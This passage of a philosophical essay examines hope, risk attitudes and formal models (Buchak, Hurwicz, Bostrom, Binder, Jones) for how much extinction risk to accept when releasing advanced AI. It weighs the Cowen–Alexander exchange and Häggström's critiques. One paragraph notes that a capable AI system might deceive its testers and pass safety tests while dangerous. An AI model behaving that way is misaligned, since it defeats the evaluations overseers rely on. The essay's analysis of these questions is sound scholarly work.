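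Hope in this sense differs from optimism, which Pettit describes as a spontaneous and perhaps unconscious habit of belief. A hopeful person adopts her assumption on purpose and can openly admit that the evidence doesn't support it. Pettit concedes that she may not want to hear all the evidence, because her hope might not survive it, but he denies that she is deceiving herself.

In *The value of hope*, Bovens (1999) argues that hoping for something involves picturing it, as well as wanting it and believing it possible. He argues that hope can be both useful and valuable in itself, but grants that hoping is in tension with forming accurate beliefs. This matters to anyone estimating a danger, because a person who keeps picturing success may come to think it more likely than it is.

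### Preparing for the worst as well

Döring (2014), in *What May I Hope?*, complains that Pettit's hopeful person follows only the first half of the proverb "hope for the best but prepare for the worst." Her counterexample reuses the builder. A person who fears falling into debt also wants to stay out of it. If she thinks she will probably fall into debt, substantial hope would mean acting as if she will stay solvent, which would leave her worse off. Döring also thinks that Pettit misdescribes his own examples. A seriously ill patient who accepts a dangerous treatment is trying to avoid death by every means available, not acting as if he will recover.

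The point about the patient is a little unfair, because Pettit also allows a hopeful person to assume only that success has a good chance, and a patient who assumes that has every reason to accept the treatment. The debt example is harder to answer, because even a homeowner who assumes only a good chance of staying solvent may borrow too much. Pettit could reply that hope is for people in danger of losing heart, while the homeowner is in danger of overspending, but she could easily be in both dangers at once.

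She can deal with both by using different assumptions for different decisions. She can act as if she had a good chance of staying solvent when deciding whether to keep looking for extra work, and as if she will probably fall short when deciding how much to borrow. The leaders of a dangerous project could do the same by encouraging their researchers to work as if they will solve a safety problem, while making their own plans as if the researchers won't.

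Döring doesn't think hope is a strategy. She compares Pettit's account to Pascal's wager, in which a person decides to believe in God because the expected reward is so large. The reward gives him a reason to make himself believe, but no reason to think that God exists. Similarly, the benefits of hoping give people a reason to make themselves hope, but don't show that the outcome is worth hoping for. In her view, hope is an emotion that presents something good as possible without specifying how probable it is. The parents of an abducted child, for example, can know that a safe return is extremely unlikely and still hope for it.

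On this account, a hopeful person can still estimate the odds accurately and buy insurance. But she cannot use her hope to work out how much danger to accept, so she needs another way to decide that.

### Giving a long shot extra weight

In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) imagines two novelists, Gabriel and Jules, whose manuscripts have been rejected by the same six publishers. Both badly want to succeed and think it unlikely, but Gabriel keeps sending out revised versions while Jules looks for other work. Rioux asks how hope could make it rational for Gabriel to carry on without making it irrational for Jules to stop.

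Rioux finds earlier accounts of hope unsatisfactory. The philosopher Adrienne Martin thinks that hopeful people fantasise about success and discover new reasons to want it. Rioux objects that Gabriel and Jules may want success equally, and that a fantasy can also put people off. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun thinks that hope gives people a background sense of a future in which they succeed, and so helps them stick to a decision they have already made. Rioux replies that, on this view, hope makes no difference to whether carrying on is the better choice.

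Rioux's own answer is that hopeful people direct their attention differently. Gabriel attends more to how good success would be than to the odds against it, so he cares more about choosing a course that might go very well than one that will very probably go fairly well. She argues that this can be rational under risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013.

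For a gamble with two possible outcomes, we can write the ordinary expected value as

worst + p × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the best outcome. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, her theory agrees with ordinary expected value. A person with r(p) = p² is averse to risk, because she gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. A person with r(p) = √p gives it more.

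Suppose, again with invented numbers, that giving up is worth 10 to each novelist, success is worth 100 and failure is worth 0. Both men put the chance of success at 5%. Jules weights it at 0.05, so carrying on is worth 5 to him and he should stop. Gabriel weights it at √0.05, or about 0.22, so carrying on is worth about 22 to him and he should continue. They agree about every probability and the value of each outcome. Orthodox decision theorists reject Buchak's theory because it lets an outcome that two options share affect the choice between them. But the theory gives a precise sense in which hope can change what is worth doing without changing anyone's beliefs.

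### The coefficient of optimism

Buchak's function needs a probability to work on. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for choices in which nobody has one. It values each option at

α × best + (1 − α) × worst,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 called the coefficient of optimism. At α = 0 only the worst outcome counts, which is the maximin rule. At α = 1 only the best outcome counts. The table applies the rule to three policies for a new technology, with invented payoffs.

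| | Best outcome | Worst outcome | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −200 | −170 | −50 | 70 |
| Test for longer | 60 | −20 | −12 | 20 | 52 |
| Prohibit | 10 | −10 | −8 | 0 | 8 |

Prohibition has the highest value if α is below about 0.17, longer testing if α is between about 0.17 and 0.82, and immediate release if α is above about 0.82. Even a fairly optimistic person would reject immediate release here, because its worst outcome is so much worse than those of the other options.

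The Hurwicz formula is the same as worst + α × (best − worst), so α has the same role as p in ordinary expected value and r(p) in Buchak's theory. Unlike p and r(p), α stays the same however likely success is. A person who applied the rule with α = 0.5 to a one-in-a-million chance would treat it as an even bet. Hurwicz meant the rule for cases of complete ignorance, but people usually know something about a technology, and anyone who uses the rule has to ignore what they know.

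The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. If engineers discovered many new ways for the release to go wrong, its value would not change unless one was worse than −200. A supporter could also make the release look better just by imagining a greater success. If the best outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100, immediate release would be worth 400 at α = 0.5, far more than the 20 for further testing. Because α describes the chooser's temperament, evidence about the technology could not settle what α should be.

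### Freedom to innovate and the bad prognosis

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in the mid-2000s as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He begins from the great value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should judge its risks by the available science instead of popular fears, and should consider the drawbacks of the restriction, including lost benefits. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. More puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions and gives known dangers priority over hypothetical ones.

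The proactionary principle allows some restrictions, and More's demand that people consider the downsides of regulation is similar to Sunstein's. The principle's weakness is that it gives hypothetical dangers low priority. This suits products like air bags, but when a technology could cause irreversible harm, the worst danger stays hypothetical until it is too late to act.

Hans Jonas takes the opposite view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When people disagree about the long-term effects of a powerful technology, he thinks the bad prognosis should take priority over the good. One of his reasons is that evolution proceeds in small steps and can withstand many mistakes, whereas modern technology takes a few enormous steps. Another is that a technology gains momentum once people depend on it, so later corrections become harder. He accepts that nobody can act without putting other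 people's interests at some risk. But he denies that anyone may risk humanity's whole existence for an improvement, however great.

Jonas's title is a reply to *The Principle of Hope*, a three-volume work of the 1950s by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch thought that hope for a world that does not yet exist helps drive history and culture, and he expected socialism and technology to free people from drudgery. Jonas objected that the Earth could not supply the food, materials and energy for such a utopia. He also rejected the idea that authentic human life still lies in the future and that everyone who has lived so far was only a preliminary version of a human being.

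On its own, Jonas's rule has the same problem that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle, because holding back can also have a bad prognosis. But Jonas allows people to take an extreme gamble to avert a supreme evil, though not to gain a supreme good, since they can live without the good. His rule therefore forbids gambling humanity's existence on a technology that would make a tolerable world much richer, but the gamble might be permissible if humanity would probably perish without the technology. This gives supporters of fast development a reason to present it as a rescue, and they should have to show that the danger is real.

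### Going ahead without knowing

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues for going ahead with AI despite deep uncertainty. He points out that when printing began, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring. It helped to cause the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including human extinction.

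Cowen warns that people who keep arguing about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than how things might hold together. Jonas thought almost the reverse, that distant harms do not naturally come to mind, so people have a duty to work at imagining them. Cowen does support research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

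He also considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay where we are. Americans have lived most of their lives in physical safety and without radical technological change, and he expects at least the technological stability to end whatever anyone decides. The question is then whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", because AI could bring immense benefits, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American power, while waiting might let China take the lead. He sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

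In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it a fallacy to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He compares AI to a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the ship was going to do, but that would not be a reason to stop worrying about it.

Alexander considers three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. One is to point out that few things have ever threatened to kill everyone. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*. He says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The estimate depends on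 which events one thinks AI resembles.

Another version is to count extinction as one of a hundred possibilities and so give it a 1% chance. Anyone could lower that figure by imagining more scenarios, as Alexander shows with aliens who might have come to buy uranium or convert us to their religion. The remaining version is to assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander recalls that doctors denied, before anyone had studied the question, that the new coronavirus could spread between people. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and he wants Cowen to give a number too.

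Alexander adds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about counting scenarios. Someone totally uncertain whether AI would bring extinction, stagnation or a golden age would have to give each a 50% chance, for a total of 150%. His demand for a number is still reasonable, because "a distant possibility" could mean 1% or 10%, and these may call for very different policies.

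Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety, but his reply leaves out Cowen's claim, also part of the Marginal Revolution post's argument, that we can't stay where we are. If that claim is true, the plane comparison is misleading, because the passengers have no safe airport to wait in.

Even if change is coming, Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow, because people can still choose a faster or slower version, with more or fewer safeguards. To show that the faster version is better, he would have to compare the two, as in the example of the five-year wait. He can hardly make that comparison while insisting that no one can foresee the results. Yet he does make forecasts, including that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. He cannot fairly apply his agnosticism to predictions of harm and exempt predictions of benefit.

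A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down, even though nobody could have predicted the full social effects of nuclear power. Cowen accepts that people can make short-term predictions, if imperfectly. Some warnings about AI concern how a particular system will behave soon after its release, and his examples from the history of printing and fire don't bear on those.

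Cowen and Alexander each wrote a further reply, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*. In September 2026, Cowen was still challenging people who worry about AI, now to make forecasts that investors could use (Yglesias 2026, *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*). Yglesias says the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly bullish, and some of it, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, paid off well. Such advice is weak evidence against their worries, because a person can expect AI to be both very profitable and very dangerous, and nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

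### Hoping at other people's expense

The novelist who keeps writing mostly risks his own time and income. Rioux also retells Martin's case of Bess, a cancer patient who joins an early trial of an experimental drug because she hopes to be among the 1% it cures. Her hope gives her a good reason to join, but it would be a terrible reason for a doctor to enrol another patient without asking.

Hope raises the chance of success only by keeping people at work. It can therefore be a good reason for researchers to spend years on a safety problem that they will probably fail to solve. It has much less effect once the work is finished and somebody has to decide whether to release the product. Häggström's taxi driver cannot narrow the gap in the bridge by hoping. If a safety method has a 10% chance of working when researchers do their best, whoever decides on the release should use that figure, even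 if the researchers needed to act as if it were higher.

A hopeful person can also find a bad gamble attractive because of the weight they give to success. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −1,000, while holding back is worth 0. The release has an expected value of −10. A person with Gabriel's attitude, r(p) = √p, would value it at about +43 and go ahead. A person with r(p) = p² would value it at −109.

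Buchak's theory allows either attitude for someone choosing for herself. Buchak argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) that when we choose for other people, we should assume they have the most cautious reasonable attitude unless we know otherwise. If r(p) = p² counts as reasonable, that rules out the release. A developer could answer that he is exposed to the disaster too. That shows he is sincere, but it doesn't give him other people's permission, just as the taxi driver doesn't get his passengers' permission by sharing their danger.

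A person who hopes for the best can still take precautions. Aschenbrenner recommends doing both in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He thinks the best policy during the Covid pandemic was to make vaccines as fast as possible while people wore masks and voluntarily kept their distance. For AI, he proposes a crash programme of alignment research modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines, rather than shutting AI down or simply going ahead. But some precautions don't work against some losses. The homeowner's $10,000 reserve pays for an overrun after it happens, but no fund could compensate people for extinction, so protection against extinction has to work in advance.

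A sick man who hopes to recover can reasonably ask his friends not to tell him the survival statistics, but a developer can't reasonably ignore the results of safety tests, because other people's lives depend on them. Saying that he was only hoping wouldn't excuse him. Pettit argues that hope isn't self-deception, because hopeful people know the evidence is against them. But a developer who knows of an unjustifiable danger to others and acts as if it weren't there is close to being reckless in the legal sense.

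People can also hope for restraint. Pettit thinks that groups often hold together only because each member acts as if the others will do their part, and that they fall apart when members go back to their private doubts. An international agreement to slow down a dangerous technology would be a joint project of this kind. Cowen dismissed such agreements in 2023, when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. If every government reasons as he did, none will try to reach one, and his prediction will come true. A government that acted more hopefully would still have to check whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement, because simply assuming that they were would leave it exposed if they were not.

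## Models of how much danger to accept and when to proceed

Several writers have tried to calculate how much danger to accept and how long to wait. Their models resemble the example of the five-year wait, in which delay makes a technology safer but leaves people exposed to dangers that the technology might remove. The answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades, mainly because the models differ in which dangers and which people they include.

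### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because staying as we are isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths.

He prefers to imagine a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Her risk of dying is far higher on the day of the operation, but if it succeeds she gains many healthier years. Whether and when she should have it depends on her attitude to risk, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

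Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may come to exist, for later work.

His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person would live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

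(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. At x = 95%, for example, life expectancy is 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years, more than the 40 years otherwise expected, even though everyone would probably die on the first day.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does little about ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%. The 97% figure therefore depends more on the assumed cure for ageing than on anything about AI. Bostrom has told critics that he meant only to show that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk would be acceptable. He added further models because this one leaves out timing and other factors.

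### How long to wait

In the second model, people can postpone the launch while researchers make it safer. They die at a rate m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch and at a rate m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate r, so that after t years it is P(t) = p₀e^(−rt). The expected number of remaining years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

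The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below that level, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives the best delays under this formula.

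| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
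| *Launch once the risk is below* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1.0%* |

Bostrom finds that the best wait before launch is usually short. If safety research is very fast, it soon lowers the risk enough to launch. If it is very slow, a year of waiting lowers the risk only a little, while 2.5% of the population dies. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and research makes slow but useful progress. If research makes no progress and the risk is above 97%, the best choice is never to launch.

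The first column is hard to accept as advice. Under its assumptions, the best choice is to launch immediately with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because safety research is too slow to be worth waiting for. But the speed of research is partly a choice. If extra spending could make the risk fall by 10% a year instead of 1%, people starting from 50% would do best to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. Their life expectancy would rise from 700 years to about 910. So when progress is slow, even someone who cares only about living longer has reason to fund more research before considering a launch.

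### Discounting and the value of extra years

The calculations so far count a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Many people care less about something just because it is further away, which economists call pure time preference. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, typically 3% a year. In the simple model, discounting favours waiting, because it greatly reduces the value of the potential gain, most of which is life in the distant future, while the years soon lost to an early death keep nearly their full value.

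The effect can reverse if life after the launch is better as well as longer, since delay then also postpones the better life. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, his formulas give these limits on the risk at which it is best to launch immediately:

| Life after the launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% |

With 3% discounting and the same rate of safety progress, the limit on acceptable risk never exceeds 34%, however good the resulting life would be. Above that level of risk, even someone who wants that life as much as possible should wait, because waiting improves her chance of getting it.

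Extra years may also lose value as a life gets longer. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. To allow for this, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, in line with health economists' estimates of 0.65 to 0.85. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life instead of 35 times. In the launch-or-never choice, the limit falls from 97% to about 93%. With a power of 0.25, it would be 59%. The economists' estimates describe how people value ordinary lifespans, so applying them to a 1,400-year life is largely guesswork.

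### The old, the young and the badly off

People have conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average of 40 remaining years obscures. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the same formula, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years. Sick people have the same reason to hurry as old people, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose.

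On a prioritarian view, benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but this only partly offsets their lower life expectancy.

The argument depends on how one decides who is worse off. On one view, people who have already lived a long time are better off, so the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom disagrees, and imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a drug, of which there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less time.

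He also considers the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view the best delay would be significantly longer, because the old would gain little from an early launch, while the young would be risking a normal lifespan. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive only because old age now usually involves illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would endanger their grandchildren to extend them. Bostrom accepts that some would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this is roughly offset by young people's wish for their parents to live.

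### The case for a late pause

Safety research may go much faster once researchers can test the finished system in a restricted setting, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. After the system is finished, Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

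In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the first stage lasts three months, and the second a year. A pause of 15 months would lower the risk to about 11%. Another 15 months at 5% a year would lower it only to 10.4%. About 3% of the population would die during each period, but the first would reduce the risk by almost nine percentage points and the second by less than one.

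Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly at first and then slow down before full deployment, when safety work is more productive. In many of his scenarios, they should even speed up early development to reach that period sooner. Following only the first half of this advice is risky, because a developer who hurries and then can't slow down loses time for early safety work without gaining time for the more productive work later. Bostrom notes that the leading developer could pause alone only until a competitor caught up, and that current leads are a few months. Competition is therefore likely to cut short the part of his plan that does most for safety.

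He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. If the risk at the time of a test is R, the system fails with probability R. A pass makes the lower values more likely, so by Bayes' rule one pass would reduce the average from 50% to about 20%, and a second to about 12%, even without any safety work in between. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

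Such a large change in the estimate after two tests depends on a dangerous system failing them as often as it would fail after launch. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a capable enough system might deceive its testers. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, two passes would leave the estimate at 50%.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could also do harm. If governments called one too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause and make the eventual jump in AI more abrupt. And a temporary halt could become permanent. These are mostly reasons to design a pause carefully, and he warns that his models do not by themselves support any particular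 policy.

### One person's danger and humanity's

The ideal launch date for people alive today might be much too early for humanity as a whole, as a simple model that Binder published in 2021 shows. Bostrom describes the model as a trade-off between the background danger that accumulates during the wait and the one-off danger of launching.

Let m be the background hazard rate and P(t) the risk of a launch at time t. The launch permanently removes the background danger if it succeeds. The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−mt), so the overall chance of success is

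S(t) = e^(−mt)(1 − P(t)).

Its derivative is

S′(t) = e^(−mt)[−m(1 − P(t)) − P′(t)].

It equals zero when

−P′(t)/(1 − P(t)) = m.

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch is improving. People should wait as long as it exceeds the background hazard. If P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), the condition becomes rP = m(1 − P), and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to m/(m + r). The wait is

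t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m + r)/m).

Suppose, using inputs that are not Binder's, that the launch risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, so r = (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139. If m is 2.5% a year, the average person's chance of dying, the best time to launch is after about 1.9 years, when the risk is 15.3%. If m is 0.1% a year, an assumed chance that something else destroys humanity, the best time is after about 24 years, when the risk is 0.7%.

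| | Launch now | Launch after 1.9 years | Launch after 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average person lives to see a safe launch | 80% | 80.7% | 54.5% |
| Humanity survives to a safe launch | 80% | 84.6% | 96.9% |

The short wait hardly improves the individual's prospects, while the long wait cuts her chance of benefiting by about a third. Launching at the individual's best time instead of humanity's would lower humanity's chance of survival by 12 percentage points. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about the launch date by more than twenty years, only because some are concerned with an individual's death and others with human extinction.

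The 0.1% is itself a guess. Ord's estimate for natural threats alone is about 0.0001% a year, which would make the best wait about 74 years. But if the background hazard never falls, launching eventually is always the best choice in the model, because a world that waits forever is certain to meet some other disaster. This conclusion no longer holds if people can reduce those other dangers without the technology, or if a successful launch wouldn't remove them.

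Binder also points out that a government afraid for its own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. With the same launch risk, a government that expected a 1% chance of its own destruction each year would do best to launch after about eight years, at a risk of 6.7%. If researchers published a method during that time that cut the risk from 10% to 6%, the government might launch at once instead of continuing to wait. Humanity would still have been better off waiting until the risk fell to 0.7%. Sharing the method could therefore increase the total danger, even though it made the system safer.

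### Growth against extinction

The economists Charles Jones and Robert Hall argued in 2007 that as societies get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on health, because another car or a larger house adds less and less to a comfortable life, while another year of that life stays valuable. In a 2016 paper, Jones argued that for this reason it can be right to slow economic growth, or to direct research towards saving lives.

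Aschenbrenner used the same idea in 2020 to argue for faster growth. He suggested that humanity is in a dangerous period because it is advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing such a catastrophe. Faster growth might shorten that period and so improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

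Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) is about a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends very strongly on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

A small model of this type, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose consumption grows by 8% a year while the AI runs and stays level afterwards, and each year of running it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds 8% to consumption but carries an expected loss of 1% of v, so the planner should stop once v reaches 8. If v is 5 today, the stopping date depends on how soon growth raises it to 8.

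The parameter γ measures the curvature of the relationship between consumption and wellbeing. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At higher values of γ, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

| Curvature | How long to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 37.5 years | 31% |
| γ = 2 | 5.1 years | 4.9% |
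| γ = 3 | 2.7 years | 2.7% |

The technology is equally dangerous in every row. The planner in the first row accepts more than ten times as much risk as the planner in the last row, only because she thinks rich people still gain a lot from getting richer. Anyone who justifies a large risk by promising economic growth therefore has to defend an assumption about wellbeing as well as a forecast about AI.

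Jones also found that planners should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers death rates. Extra years of life stay valuable even when extra consumption adds little, so a planner with a highly curved utility function may accept a risk of extinction for longer lives that they would reject for greater wealth. This makes his model similar to Bostrom's, in which nearly all the benefit comes from living longer. Most of the case for accepting a high risk of extinction then depends on whether advanced AI would extend lives, and whether anything else could.

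### Doubtful benefits and other ways to live longer

Bostrom has said that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to make a point about life expectancy. In the launch-or-never model, a large risk is still acceptable unless a successful launch is very unlikely to bring such long lives. Suppose that a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with the usual 40. The average after success is then 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk is 77%. With a 1% chance of the long life, the highest acceptable risk falls to 25%.

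The models make two other generous assumptions. They give everyone the same gain, although the owners of a powerful new technology might not share it. They also treat immediate death as the worst outcome. Some critics worry more that a few people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, or that a misaligned system would keep people alive in terrible conditions. If the average failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit on acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

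Someone who mainly wants to save today's population could also look for safer ways to do it. Bostrom agrees that medical progress against ageing would justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he suggests, they might launch superintelligence after 50 years of extra safety work, while facing only about as much risk of death over that time as people now face in less than ten years. He expects AI systems short of superintelligence to help with medicine, but not quickly, because new treatments need long trials. In the meantime, such systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people to build biological weapons, which would favour a shorter wait.

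Brain preservation is a more speculative alternative. If doctors could preserve people's brains at death, and a later technology could revive them, those who died before the launch could still benefit from it. If half of those who died during the wait could eventually be revived, the effective hazard for one person in the illustration of Binder's rule would fall from 2.5% to 1.25% a year, and the best wait would rise from 1.9 years to about 6.4.

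Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain, but says almost nobody uses them and the social obstacles look formidable. He would welcome progress on preservation and anti-ageing medicine because it would allow more time. His paper doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and it treats falling death rates as a side case, not as part of the main calculation. This biases the comparison towards haste, since people who want to live longer can fund that research without risking extinction.

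### Leaving out future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is struck that Bostrom now counts only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. In a 2003 paper, he argued that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss from extinction. Bostrom once gave 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth. On that figure, Häggström calculates, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, against 8,000 if only the present population counts. Häggström had nonetheless come to regard such calculations as an impractical detour. He thought it was reason enough for caution that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Bostrom's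 paper challenges this reasoning, because it counts only people alive today and still often recommends launching.

Even a modest concern for later generations, short of longtermism, can change the answer. Suppose that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In Bostrom's model, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

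Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. If a machine were certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is slightly more than 40, so under the model, switching it on would be the better choice. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet someone who cares about the future at all might prefer this outcome to a 97% chance that everyone dies, since the survivors could have children.

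Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. He adds that the machine would produce extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which many people think matters in itself. Both are good reasons not to switch on the machine, but they are also reasons to doubt that life expectancy is the right thing to maximise. The first is also a weak defence for a developer who launches a system expecting it to kill people.

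Bostrom leaves future people out of his analysis, but he says he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it deserves some weight within a more complicated morality, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also observes that governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but a government can spend little on future people without being indifferent to whether any will exist.

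Häggström complains that these disclaimers let Bostrom disown a reckless policy while his paper promotes it. This is partly unfair, because the paper's subtitle and text both restrict its scope to existing people. But in the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that restriction, even though a patient's death in surgery, unlike human extinction, doesn't prevent all future generations from existing.

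### The Faust parameter

Aaronson avoids most of this modelling by deciding that he would accept at most a 2% probability of extinction from AI. He calls this maximum a person's Faust parameter, after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil, and regards it as a matter of individual judgement.

A fixed limit on risk is easy to state and compare, but it leaves out how much safer the technology would become if people waited. Under Binder's rule, people should launch at a 2% risk if the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the launch risk by about 5% a year. If the work reduced it by 10% a year, they should wait until it fell below 1%. Someone who could launch at a 2% risk today or a 0.5% risk next year would be foolish to launch today just because 2% met the limit.

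The number also needs to cover the whole of AI development, because risks accumulate, as Häggström warns. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, 35 releases would more likely than not end in extinction. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

Real releases are not independent. If the main danger were a flaw that all such systems shared and that would appear in the first release, surviving that release would be good evidence that the rest were safe, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But if the danger comes from greater capability, each more powerful system adds a risk that was absent from earlier releases, so a good record is much weaker evidence of safety. A cumulative limit is safer because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which of these is true. However, someone would have to track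 the total risk across rival companies, which is a problem for any risk ceiling.

### Asking the people at risk

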